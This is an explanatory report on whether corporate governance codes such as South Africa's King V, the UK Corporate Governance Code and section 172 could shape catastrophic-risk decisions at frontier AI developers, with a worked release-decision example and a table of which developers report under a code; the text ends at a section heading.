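# Stakeholder-inclusive corporate governance codes and catastrophic-risk decisions at frontier AI developers

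## What governance codes are, and which AI decisions they would have to influence

A corporate governance code is a published set of principles and practices for company boards. It covers matters such as how many directors should be independent of management, who sets executive pay, how the board oversees risk and what goes in the annual report. Most codes are not law. The best known include South Africa's King reports, the UK Corporate Governance Code and the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) addresses mainly to governments. Under all three, boards should give some attention to stakeholders, meaning anyone who affects a company or is affected by it, such as employees, customers, suppliers, communities and the public.

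Of all the stakeholders in a frontier AI developer, the public matters most. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Such models could cause catastrophic harm, for example mass casualties because someone misused a model or because its developer lost control of it. Most of the victims would own no shares in the company and might never have used its product. Governments could regulate the models directly, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, list reasons to expect trouble: regulators know less than the companies do, the industry may capture them, research can move abroad, and governments that want AI for military use may have little wish to restrain it. These problems explain the interest in how developers govern themselves. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also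 warn that reassuring governance arrangements could lull regulators into doing less than they should.

### What a board does, and whom it answers to

In a typical company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees management. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest spending, and is responsible for the accounts. Management makes most decisions without the board. Whether the board considers a new AI model depends on which decisions it has reserved for itself, so a code can affect a release only if the directors make that decision or set the rules management follows in making it.

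Directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty to the company in the UK, and to the corporation and its shareholders in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. They do not owe these duties to members of the public whom the company's product might kill, so those people cannot sue directors for neglecting them. A victim's family might sue the company for the injury, but that is a different claim and comes after the event. Shareholders can sometimes bring a derivative claim, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors. These claims seldom succeed over ordinary business decisions because courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith.

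Company law binds every company formed in a given state or country, wherever its shares trade. Listing rules bind companies whose shares trade on a particular exchange, and the exchange or a financial regulator can censure a company that breaks them or halt trading in its shares. Safety regulation applies to an activity, whatever kind of organization carries it out. For example, a drug maker needs a regulator's approval for a new drug whether it is a listed company, a family firm or a charity, and the regulator can refuse.

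A governance code usually has no sanctions of its own. It gets its force from a listing rule that requires companies to report against it. This requirement takes two main forms. Under *comply or explain*, a company must follow each provision or state publicly why it does not. Under *apply and explain*, the approach of the King reports, the company is assumed to apply the principles and must describe how it does so.

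A hypothetical code might say that "the board should obtain an independent safety assessment before releasing a high-risk model". Under comply or explain, a company could release a model without the assessment and still follow the code by writing in its annual report that competition had made the delay too costly. Under apply and explain, the code would state something broader, perhaps that the board governs the risks of its technology responsibly, and the company would describe its committees and procedures. Comply or explain would at least reveal the missing assessment, which a well-written description of procedures could hide. Under either approach, readers may not see the company's account until the annual report comes out, months after the release.

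### Three views of what directors are for

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run the company for its shareholders' financial benefit. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, US corporate law contains this norm, most clearly in Delaware, so profit should prevail when it truly conflicts with safety. They add that, in practice, the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers considerable discretion. Habit and markets push managers towards profit as much as courts do.

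*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out an account of that pressure by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a company's shareholders would all prefer it to behave well, but a bidder offers to buy their shares at a premium, which it can afford because it plans to raise profits by behaving badly. Each shareholder holds too few shares to decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and adopt the profitable bad behaviour themselves. They may do the same even without a bidder, since many believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". The bidder's part of the account requires a listed company with scattered shareholders, though, and several AI developers have a founder with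 enough votes to reject any bid.

UK company law takes an approach called enlightened shareholder value. Directors work for the shareholders, but in doing so they must have regard to employees, customers, the community and the environment. The reasoning is that a company that poisons its neighbours, for example, will probably do badly in the end, so a sensible director considers their interests too.

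Under the stakeholder-inclusive approach, boards weigh stakeholders' legitimate interests for their own sake, not only as a means to shareholder returns. Harm to a company's neighbours therefore counts even when causing it would be profitable. The approach was briefly popular in the United States in 2019, when the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, endorsed a version of it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a substantial backlash since then, with many companies retreating from their environmental and social commitments.

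### The decisions at issue

A code could reach the risks of a frontier developer only by way of particular decisions:

- **Training:** whether to start a training run expected to produce a much more capable model, and what would make the company stop it partway.
- **Internal use:** what the company lets an unreleased model do on its own systems, such as writing code or running research. A model can cause harm here before any customer has seen it.
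- **Release:** whether to offer the model to the public, to selected customers or to nobody, and whether to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which the company cannot afterwards recall.
- **Security:** how much to spend on keeping the weights from thieves, including hostile governments.
- **Safety budgets:** how many people and how much computing power go to testing and safeguards when the same resources could go into the next product.
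- **Pausing:** whether to halt training or withdraw a model already on sale.

These decisions affect one another. A company that has spent its safety budget badly may have no evidence to justify a pause, and weak security can turn a cautious internal release into an uncontrolled public one. Release decisions are the easiest to quantify.

### A release decision with numbers

A board might have to decide whether to release a new model that would gain the company $5 billion but carry a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing society $10 trillion. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that. Limited liability means that its shareholders owe nothing further once it is bankrupt, so the victims bear the rest of the cost.

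| | The company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss (0.1% of that) | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Average result of releasing | **+$4.5 billion** | **−$5 billion** |

The social column includes the company's own gain and loss but, for simplicity, no other benefit from the model. In a disaster, the company pays at most a twentieth of the damage. Economists call the rest a negative externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in making it.

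A board that follows shareholder primacy should release the model. If the directors declined, the business judgment rule would probably protect them as long as they could connect their caution to the company's long-run interests, but nobody could force them to decline.

Under enlightened shareholder value, directors reach the same answer after an extra step. They consider the community, and then ask how harm to it would affect the company. The company already loses everything it has in the disaster, so making the disaster ten times worse for everyone else would not change the calculation. A further expected cost to the company of more than $4.5 billion could change it, for example from customers leaving, staff resigning in protest, or a government tightening its rules.

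A stakeholder-inclusive board that counts a dollar of loss the same whoever bears it should not release the model as it stands, and should look for a safer version. Suppose that $1 billion of extra safeguards would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%. Society's expected result would rise from minus $5 billion to plus $2 billion, so the stakeholder-inclusive board would buy the safeguards. The company's expected result would fall from $4.5 billion to $3.9 billion, because it would spend $1 billion to remove $0.4 billion of its own expected loss, so a shareholder-minded board judging by these figures would not buy them.

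In practice, people's estimates of the probabilities often differ by large factors, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on. With the original figures, release is bad for society on average once the chance of disaster passes 0.05%, but bad for the company only once it passes 1%. One team of experts might put the chance at 0.02% and another at 0.5%. Release would then be good for society only on the first estimate, but good for shareholders on both. So, at least within that range, a board that thinks only of shareholders has little reason to pay for a better estimate, while a stakeholder-inclusive board has a strong one.

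CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the market briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Using $2 trillion instead of $500 billion raises the expected private loss to $2 billion, but release is still profitable.

However, a stakeholder-inclusive duty constrains a board less than the arithmetic implies. Users are stakeholders too, and if the board believes the model will bring them $6 billion of benefit beyond what they pay for it, the social total turns positive and the release goes ahead. Such a claim is easy to make and hard to check, though a board could make it honestly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein stress that AI's benefits to outsiders may matter as much as its harms. They also point out that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month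 later. A board can then argue that its own release adds only a fraction of the 0.1%.

Not all stakeholders want caution. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others who hold a large stake in a start-up's future profits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and OpenAI's own staff got him reinstated. An employee with a lot of stock faces much the same calculation as any other shareholder in the table above. If a code directs the board to listen to stakeholders but doesn't specify which ones or how much weight to give them, the board may hear from more people who favour release.

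### Four questions to put to any code

What separates a code with some grip on this decision from one without it comes down to four questions:

1. Who is bound? A code for listed companies does not reach a private one, and a duty on a parent company may not reach the subsidiary that builds the model.
2. What must the board do? It might have to reach a particular result, follow a procedure, or merely consider something.
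3. What do outsiders learn? The timing counts here as well as the content.
4. Who can enforce? That could be a regulator, an exchange, a court, the shareholders, or nobody.

The fourth needs care because people outside a company often influence it without any code. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) surveys nine kinds of actor who can influence a company, from managers and workers to the media and governments. Its examples include Google's departure from Project Maven, a US military project to classify drone video. Workers leaked the story, the press published it, and the workers then signed an open letter. A code deserves credit only for what it adds to such pressure. The survey also shows that much of the formal power belongs to investors, who can vote on resolutions, replace the board and file lawsuits,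 while workers and the public have to persuade others to act.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein would treat who chooses the directors as the most important part of that question. They think statements of purpose, duties to consider the public, and disclosure do little to stop a company that treats the public interest as a pretext. They point to organisations where someone other than investors elects the board, such as worker cooperatives and credit unions, and suggest that AI safety organisations or a government might appoint one or two directors. Governance codes work mostly through duties and disclosure, two of the tools they consider weak.

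### Which developers report under a code

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Code" means a governance code that the company must report against, and excludes exchange rules and documents addressed to governments.

| Developer | Place of incorporation | Legal form | Stock exchange | Governance code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | Public benefit corporation, under a nonprofit | Not listed | None |
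| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | Nasdaq | None |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Delaware | Corporation | Nasdaq | None |
| Microsoft | Washington State | Corporation | Nasdaq | None |
| Meta | Delaware | Corporation | Nasdaq | None |
| SpaceX (AI division, formerly xAI) | Texas | Corporation | Nasdaq and Nasdaq Texas | None |
| Mistral | France | Simplified joint-stock company | None known | None |
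| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | Limited company | New York and Hong Kong | Hong Kong code |
| Tencent | Cayman Islands | Limited company | Hong Kong | Hong Kong code |
| Moonshot | China (main operating company) | Private company | None known | None |
| Z.AI | China | Joint-stock company | Hong Kong | Hong Kong code |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands | Limited company | Hong Kong | Hong Kong code |

Four of the twelve report under a governance code, in each case Hong Kong's comply-or-explain code. No parent company has its main listing in London or Johannesburg, so neither the UK code nor the King reports bind any of them. Place of incorporation is a poor guide to whether a code applies. Tencent and MiniMax are Cayman companies with their businesses in China, but they fall under Hong Kong's code because their shares trade there.

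Some of the American entries are very recent. SpaceX acquired xAI in February, according to the *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public in June. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a US for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes it as set to become the most valuable PBC. The PBC duty comes from Delaware statute and does not subject the company to a governance code.

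OpenAI is also a PBC. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a share offering while remaining "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Altman then postponed the offering to 2027, calling the moment "ill-advised" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By November the company's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

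US exchanges do impose governance rules, and the four questions apply to them too. Nasdaq generally requires the companies it lists to have a majority of independent directors, an audit committee of independent directors, and independent control over executive pay and director nominations. Companies disclose who sits on the board and which directors count as independent, and Nasdaq can delist a company that will not comply. The New York Stock Exchange has similar rules and also requires companies to write and publish their own governance guidelines. Neither exchange has a stakeholder code, and a Nasdaq company facing the release decision could follow all of these rules without discussing the $10 trillion.

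Even these rules are looser for companies in which one person holds most of the votes. After its share sale, SpaceX has one class of shares with one vote each and another with ten, and holders of the second class elect a majority of the board. This lets Elon Musk decide the outcome of shareholder votes. It also makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and the company told investors that it would use the resulting exemptions from some governance requirements. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public one. Investors who buy shares in such companies get the disclosures that US securities law requires and can sue if those mislead them, but they have very little say over who sits on the board that would decide on a release.

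## South Africa's King Code and its provisions on AI

The King reports are the best-known governance codes built on the stakeholder-inclusive approach. The Institute of Directors in South Africa publishes them with a committee named after its first chairman, the former judge Mervyn King. The newest, King V, covers organisations that develop and distribute AI as well as those that only use it, so in principle it could apply to a frontier developer's release decision.

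The first King Report came out in 1994 and the second in 2002. The first four reports all take a stakeholder-inclusive approach, according to *The evolution of the stakeholder-inclusive approach in the King Reports*. Under King III, which took effect in March 2010, boards consider the legitimate interests of shareholders, employees, suppliers, communities and others in a way that suits the company's long-term sustainability, according to KPMG's *Corporate Governance and King III* (2016). King IV followed in 2016. It replaced King III's 75 principles with 17 and introduced "apply and explain". The Johannesburg Stock Exchange (JSE) then made disclosure under King IV mandatory for listed companies, according to a timeline in SAICA's *Sustainability Snapshot April 2026 Issue 9* (2026).

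The institute released a draft of King V in February 2025 and received 136 submissions on it, according to the consultancy Trialogue. The final code came out on 31 October 2025 and applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, though Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025) notes that companies may adopt it earlier.

### How the code fits together

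King V has 13 principles, on leadership, ethics, strategy, reporting, the make-up of the board, its committees, delegation to management, risk, compliance, technology, pay, assurance and stakeholders. Each principle states an aim, and the 150 recommended practices grouped under the principles are more concrete. Under Principle 8, for example, the aim is for the board to govern risk so that the organisation can pursue its strategy, and one recommended practice is to determine how much risk the organisation is willing to take.

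According to the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), boards should not treat the code's practices as rules. Boards may adapt the practices to the organisation's size, complexity and expected impact on society, so a developer with few staff and a dangerous model could not justify weaker practices by its small size alone.

Companies report on all this through a standard form, the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Disclosure Framework 2025* (2025). For each principle, the board declares that it has implemented every recommended practice except the ones it lists by number. It explains why it left those out and what it did instead. In most of the remaining entries, the board states whether it "is satisfied" with something. It also says whether it thinks applying King V has created value for the organisation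 within its economic, social and environmental context. The board approves the completed form, which goes on the company's website, and reviews it at least once a year.

The list of exceptions brings "apply and explain" closer to "comply or explain", because a board must now disclose the procedures it lacks as well as those it has. Mondaq's *From compliance to consequence* argues that a weak explanation now leaves a board exposed, because the form draws attention to the board's reasons. This works only where the code's recommendations are specific enough for readers to see when a board hasn't followed them.

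### Whose interests count

Under Principle 13, the board takes a stakeholder-inclusive approach while acting in the long-term best interests of the organisation. None of the 150 practices defines those interests, and their definition matters a great deal for the release decision in the previous section, which carried a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

"The organisation" could mean an entity with a future of its own, separate from its current shareholders. A board that took this view might worry about a 0.1% chance of destroying the company more than the expected loss of $0.5 billion suggests, because the company, unlike its shareholders, can't spread that risk across many companies. The board would still not count harm to the public beyond the company's own ruin. Several practices fit this view, including that boards should analyse stakeholders' interests for the "risks and opportunities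 to the organisation" that arise from them.

Alternatively, harm to society could count directly, regardless of its effect on the company. Under the February draft of the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa* (2025), directors should take responsibility for the organisation's "actual and reasonably expected impact" on society and future generations. When they approve a strategy, they should consider how to avoid or mitigate its negative effects on people. The draft also contrasts the stakeholder-inclusive approach with the primacy of those who provide financial capital.

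The second view fits the code's philosophy better, but the first fits its practices on risk, and those are the practices a board would work through before releasing a model.

### Principle 10

Principle 10, on data, information and technology, makes the board accountable for the "effective, compliant and ethical acquisition, development, use and distribution of technology". The board should also approve the policies that govern these activities. Because the principle includes "development" and "distribution", it covers a company that trains a model and sells access to it.

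For "emerging, innovative and disruptive technologies", the board should oversee the organisation as it assesses the risks and keeps its exposure in line with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its objectives. The board sets this appetite, and the code does not limit it. A company whose board has agreed to large risks from new technology can therefore take them and still follow the practice, but it should not drift into risks the board never agreed to.

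Two further provisions apply only to AI. The first lists nine values, without ranking them: ethics, human centricity, accountability, transparency, explainability, security, privacy, fairness and trustworthiness. Nobody can yet fully explain why a frontier model produces a particular output, so a strict reading of "explainability" would rule out releasing any frontier model. Boards will presumably apply a looser standard.

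The other provision, on human control, calls for clear accountability for what AI systems do. The models, data and tools behind automated technologies should also have human oversight and override mechanisms "commensurate with the level of risk to the organisation and its stakeholders". Under this provision, at least, how much precaution a board should take depends partly on the size of the danger to outsiders, so a board could not justify weak safeguards merely by showing that the company itself had little to lose.

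The draft was stricter in several ways:

| Subject | February 2025 draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | Directors run the organisation so that it "does not adversely affect" society or future generations | Directors take responsibility for its actual and reasonably expected impact on them |
| Standards for AI | Appropriate ethical and trustworthy characteristics in "every AI system" the organisation buys, builds, uses or sells | Adherence to the nine values |
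| Human control | Oversight in line with the severity of the risk to the organisation or a third party, and identification of areas where a human must intervene | Oversight and override in line with the risk to the organisation and its stakeholders |
| Systems that keep learning | Ongoing oversight as their behaviour changes | No separate practice |

The draft also called for openness about AI that might affect third parties without human intervention. The final code includes transparency only as one of the nine values. The committee may have softened the wording on adverse effects on society because no mine or airline could promise never to cause them. The practice on systems that keep learning would have been easier to meet, and more useful for a developer whose models change after release. Override mechanisms appear only in the final version.

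### The release decision under King V

If a developer listed in Johannesburg faced the release decision, its board might never vote on it. Under King V, a board should approve a framework that divides powers between itself and management, and it may delegate its technology responsibilities to a risk committee. The board remains accountable for the committee's work and should apply its "collective mind" to what the committee reports. Computershare's *King V practical application* recommends formal delegation with clear reporting lines, and lists escalation thresholds for technology incidents among the measures that can make up for gaps. A cautious board could reserve every release above some level of danger for itself, but a board that left releases to the chief executive and reviewed the policy once a year would not clearly break any of the code's practices.

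If the decision did reach the board, the directors would have to inform themselves about the risks, including those to the public. They should have methods for identifying the interests of people whom the company's products could reasonably be expected to affect significantly. That puts the $10 trillion on the board's agenda, which no US exchange rule would do.

Many of the relevant practices, however, concern impacts that are "reasonably expected", and a board could avoid them by arguing that a disaster with a 0.1% probability does not qualify. The practices on risk assessment do not have this limit, and a conscientious board would not make that argument. But the code does not instruct boards to multiply a small probability by a very large loss, and most catastrophic risk from AI combines the two.

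King V would constrain the board most in its decision on safeguards. In the example, $1 billion of extra safeguards would remove $8 billion of expected loss to society. A board that rejected them would have to argue that the cheaper arrangements were commensurate with the risk to stakeholders, which would be difficult on these figures. It would be harder still if the company planned to publish the model's weights, because the company could then no longer override the model.

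The board would state in its annual King V disclosure form whether it was satisfied that accountability for AI was clearly established, with human oversight and override in proportion to the risk, and that the company managed the risks of disruptive technologies effectively. It would not have to name the model, give the 0.1% figure or report that it had rejected the safeguards. The disclosure might not reach the public until more than a year after the release. Reporting under King also did not prevent accounting fraud at Steinhoff, a retailer that collapsed after the fraud came to light in 2017.

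The list of exceptions might not help readers either, because no practice in the code calls for an independent safety assessment before release. Under the closest practice, the board "should consider periodic assurance" on the ethics and effectiveness of its technology. A board that considers assurance and decides against it has followed this practice, so it has no exception to declare.

Sustainability reporting could reveal more, because King V extends it to a company's significant effects on stakeholders and society, even when these don't affect its finances. The South African law firm Werksmans (2025) describes this as reporting on impact as well as financial materiality. A developer that took this seriously would have to discuss how its models might affect the public, but this practice is also qualified by the words "reasonably expected".

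After all this, the board could still lawfully release the model, with or without the safeguards. Bizcommunity's *How forward-looking legal and governance frameworks will shape business decisions* points out that King V obliges boards to consider and disclose social effects but not to put them ahead of commercial returns. The board would need a record showing that it had examined the danger, matched it to an agreed risk appetite and had a reason to think the release would be good for the company.

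### What gives the code force

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that King V is not legislation and does not by itself impose binding duties. Its most direct force comes from the JSE. The South African chapter of Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), by lawyers at the firm ENS, says the exchange's listing requirements oblige companies to adopt certain King recommendations outright and to report on the rest under apply and explain. The JSE may treat a failure to comply with King V as a breach of its own requirements, for which it can censure or penalise the company. Companies therefore have good reason to complete the form, but the JSE has no obvious ground to punish a company that completed it properly and then released a dangerous model.

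The Companies Act also supports the code by requiring some companies to have a social and ethics committee, whether or not they apply King. The requirement covers public companies, state-owned companies, and private companies with a high enough "public interest score", which depends on factors such as turnover and staff numbers. Shareholders of a public company appoint the committee at each annual meeting, and most of its members must be non-executive directors. Regulations under the Act require the committee to monitor, among other things, public safety, including the effects of the company's products.

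The committee can require information or an explanation from any director or senior executive, and it reports to shareholders at the annual meeting. Before the model was released, it could ask for the estimates behind the 0.1%, and it could later tell shareholders what it had learned. This right to information is stronger than any in King V. However, the committee cannot stop the release, and most of its members also sit on the board that approved it.

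Michalsons' *King Report King Code on corporate governance* says that judges use the King Code to interpret directors' legal duties. Judin, in *The King Report and Code*, goes further and argues that the code has become an integral part of South Africa's common law, the law judges develop through their decisions.

The judgment closest to a catastrophic-risk case is *Minister of Water Affairs and Forestry v Stilfontein Gold Mining* (2006). The government had ordered mining companies around Stilfontein to keep pumping water from their shafts so that it would not flood other mines and pollute the groundwater. The directors of Stilfontein Gold Mining resigned together, leaving the company without a board, and the High Court drew on King II in condemning them. Three years later, in *South African Broadcasting Corporation v Mpofu*, the High Court referred to King in a dispute over the state broadcaster's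 suspension of its chief executive at a board meeting for which some directors had not received proper notice.

These cases support a weaker claim than Judin's. Judges have used King as evidence of how responsible directors behave, so ignoring the code is risky for a director. But the Stilfontein directors were also evading a government order under water legislation, and the court did not have to decide whether King alone obliged them to protect their neighbours. A South African AI developer would face no comparable order. According to Chambers, as of June 2026 the country had no dedicated AI law, no express requirement for boards to oversee AI and no mandatory AI disclosure.

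### The Companies Act and shareholders

The Companies Act leaves most of the power with shareholders, despite the King Code's emphasis on stakeholders. Shareholders elect at least half of a profit company's directors and can remove any director by a simple majority, a right that the company's constitution cannot take away. Holders of a tenth of the votes can demand a meeting. If the board gave up an expected $4.5 billion by refusing to release the model, shareholders could replace it with a board that would release it.

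Directors owe their duties to the company, and owe none to third parties except creditors once the company is in financial distress. Chambers describes King V as a model in which boards consider all stakeholders "whilst prioritising shareholder interests". The code contains no such ranking, and the February draft rejected it. Boards may still put shareholders first, because shareholders elect them.

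A duty to the company can nevertheless cover some harm to outsiders. In October 2024, the Institute of Directors and the Centre for Environmental Rights, a legal campaign group, released a legal opinion that directors risk breaching their duties if they fail to manage and disclose material financial risks from climate change. Lawyers could make the same argument about AI. A developer's directors could hardly call a disaster unforeseeable if their own staff had quantified the risk. But the argument covers only the company's own losses, $500 billion of the $10 trillion.

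The Act also lets more people bring a derivative claim than US law does. Shareholders, directors, trade unions and other employee representatives can demand that the company go to court to protect its legal interests, as can anyone else with a court's permission. This could matter at an AI developer, where staff often know most about the risks. But the Act has its own business judgement rule, which would also require the directors to have a rational basis for thinking the decision best for the company. The expected gain of $4.5 billion would supply much of that basis.

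The Act also allows a company's constitution to let any named party appoint directors, as long as shareholders elect at least half. A South African developer could therefore give an AI safety organisation seats on its board, much as McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest. King V's recommended practices do not include this.

### Who has to follow it

King V binds none of the twelve developers in the previous section's table, but any organisation in any country may choose to apply it if it completes the disclosure form. A Delaware company that did so would gain a set of practices to report against, though Delaware law would still govern its directors' legal duties.

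The code's closest link to a developer is Naspers, a technology investor with its main listing in Johannesburg. Naspers controls Prosus, which has its main listing in Amsterdam and holds a little under a quarter of Tencent, one of the Chinese developers in the table. King V's practices for groups of companies apply where one organisation has a controlling interest in another, and Prosus does not control Tencent. Principle 10 covers technology "within and by the organisation", so Naspers has to report on how it governs its own AI, but the code does not require it to describe Tencent's models or how Tencent decides to release them. Naspers could still raise safety as a large shareholder, but its ability to do so does not depend on the code.

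Naspers will not publish its first disclosures under King V until mid-2027, because its financial year ends in March and the first one that King V covers began in April 2026. As of early December 2026, no company has completed a full financial year under the mandatory code, since the earliest such year began on 1 January and ends on 31 December. Companies that adopted the code early may have published something, but they are probably keener on it than most. Nobody can yet tell how many boards will declare exceptions to Principle 10, or whether statements that a board "is satisfied" will include any reasons.

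King V may reach frontier developers sooner through their customers. Banks, insurers and telecoms companies listed on the JSE buy AI services from abroad, and under Principle 10 their boards should manage the risks of outsourced technology, including by setting minimum requirements for the assurance suppliers give about their controls. A bank could refuse to sign a contract until a developer provides evidence about security or human oversight. But the bank would mostly want to know whether the model might leak its clients' data or make bad lending decisions, and South African customers are a small part of any frontier developer's sales.

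## The UK Corporate Governance Code and the duty to have regard to stakeholders

The UK's rules on stakeholders require less of a board than King V does, but unlike King V, they are partly law. The legal part is section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, which binds every director of every UK company, listed or private. The other part is the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator for audit and corporate reporting, writes for certain listed companies.

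The Code and section 172 do not cover the same companies. A Delaware company with its main listing in London would report under the Code, but section 172 would not apply to its directors. Section 172 would apply to the directors of a private AI start-up incorporated in England, but the company would not have to report under the Code.

### Section 172

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to do whatever he or she honestly believes will best help the company succeed "for the benefit of its members as a whole", the members being its shareholders. In deciding what that is, the director must have regard, among other matters, to:

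- (a) the likely long-term consequences of any decision
- (b) the interests of the company's employees
- (c) the need to foster business relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- (d) the impact of the company's operations on the community and the environment
- (e) the desirability of keeping a reputation for high standards of business conduct
- (f) the need to act fairly as between members of the company.

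People whom a misused model might kill fit most naturally under (d), as part of the community. The list is not exhaustive, so a director could not easily exclude them by arguing that a terrorist's use of a model is not one of the company's operations.

The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* describe section 172 as enlightened shareholder value and warn directors that acknowledging the factors it lists in name only is not enough. They add that a director acting in good faith is not liable for a procedural failure that made no difference to the decision. *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018), by GC100, an association of company lawyers, treats attention to employees, customers and suppliers as good business sense because they affect the company's success.

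The duty depends on what the director honestly believes. Judges generally intervene only if the director did not hold the belief, gave the matter no thought, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable director could have reached.

"The benefit of its members" is usually read to cover only members' interests as shareholders in this particular company. Arguably, the duty could be read more broadly. Many shareholders in listed companies are pension funds and index funds invested across the whole economy, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost them far more than their stake in the developer. If the phrase included those other losses, a board would have to consider losses beyond the company's own $500 billion.

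A company can change this duty through its constitution. If the constitution includes purposes other than the members' benefit, section 172 requires the board to pursue those purposes. A British developer could therefore write the prevention of catastrophic harm into its articles of association. Shareholders would normally need a 75% majority to do this, and could later undo it with the same majority.

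Large companies must also publish an annual "section 172(1) statement" on how their directors had regard to the six factors. The requirement covers private companies too, including Google DeepMind's British company, which Alphabet owns.

### What the Code adds

The first version of the Code dates from 1992. The current version, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. It covers companies listed in the commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds categories of the UK Listing Rules, wherever they are incorporated. A foreign company with only a secondary listing in London falls into a different category, so the Code does not apply to it.

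Companies must apply the UK Corporate Governance Code's broad principles and say how they did so, much as under King V. For the Code's more detailed provisions, they must either comply or explain why they have not.

White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024) sets out the Code's text. Under Principle A, the board promotes the company's long-term sustainable success, "generating value for shareholders and contributing to wider society". Under Principle B, it establishes the company's purpose, values and strategy and satisfies itself that the culture fits them. If the board finds that behaviour in the business does not match them, it should seek assurance that management has taken corrective action. An AI developer would have this kind of mismatch if it said it put safety first but its managers cut testing time to meet a launch date.

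Under the Code, the board should engage effectively with stakeholders and understand the views of the "key" ones. It should describe in the annual report how it considered those views and the section 172 factors when making decisions. The board chooses which stakeholders are key, and for most companies these are customers, suppliers and local communities, who are easy to find and consult. But an AI catastrophe could harm anyone, and the Code offers no method for consulting all the potential victims.

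The workforce gets more specific treatment. The board should use one or more of three methods:

- a director appointed from the workforce
- a formal workforce advisory panel
- a non-executive director whom the board designates to represent workers' views.

A board that uses none of the Code's workforce engagement methods must explain its alternative and why it thinks that alternative is effective. Employees at a frontier developer may know about a danger long before the directors do, so these methods could matter more there than at a retailer. But a worker on the board has only one vote and owes the same section 172 duty as the other directors. A designated non-executive hears only what staff choose to report, and staff with valuable shares may not raise concerns that would delay a launch.

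Under Provision 6, staff should also be able to report problems confidentially and, if they wish, anonymously. The board should regularly review these reports and ensure that someone independent can investigate them. A safety researcher who thought management had understated a model's risks could use this channel to reach the board before release. If a director shared the concern and could not resolve it, the minutes should record it under Provision 8. A non-executive who resigned over it should write to the chair, who would circulate the letter to the board, but the public would see neither the letter nor the minutes.

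### Provision 29

The Code's newest requirement concerns internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its risks within bounds. The government had asked the FRC to strengthen this part of the Code, as the FRC's *Preparing your framework* (2025) explains. Provision 29 works as follows:

1. The board monitors the company's risk management and internal controls during the year.
2. At least once a year, it reviews how effective they are. The review covers all "material" controls, including financial, operational, reporting and compliance controls.
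3. In the annual report, it describes how it did the monitoring and the review.
4. It declares whether the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, the last day of the financial year.
5. It describes any material control that was not working effectively on that date, and what the company has done or will do about it.

The 2018 Code already required boards to monitor, review and report, but the declaration and the description of failures are new. Both apply to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. As of early December 2026, no company has had to make a declaration, and companies whose year ends in December will publish their first in early 2027.

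Mondaq's *Corporate law update* (2026) calls the provision Britain's answer to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial controls. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* compares the two. The American regime covers controls over financial reporting and requires an accounting firm to vouch for management's assessment, and a regulator enforces it. The British provision also covers operational controls, which could include a developer's safeguards, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the declaration.

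### Whether a safeguard would count as material

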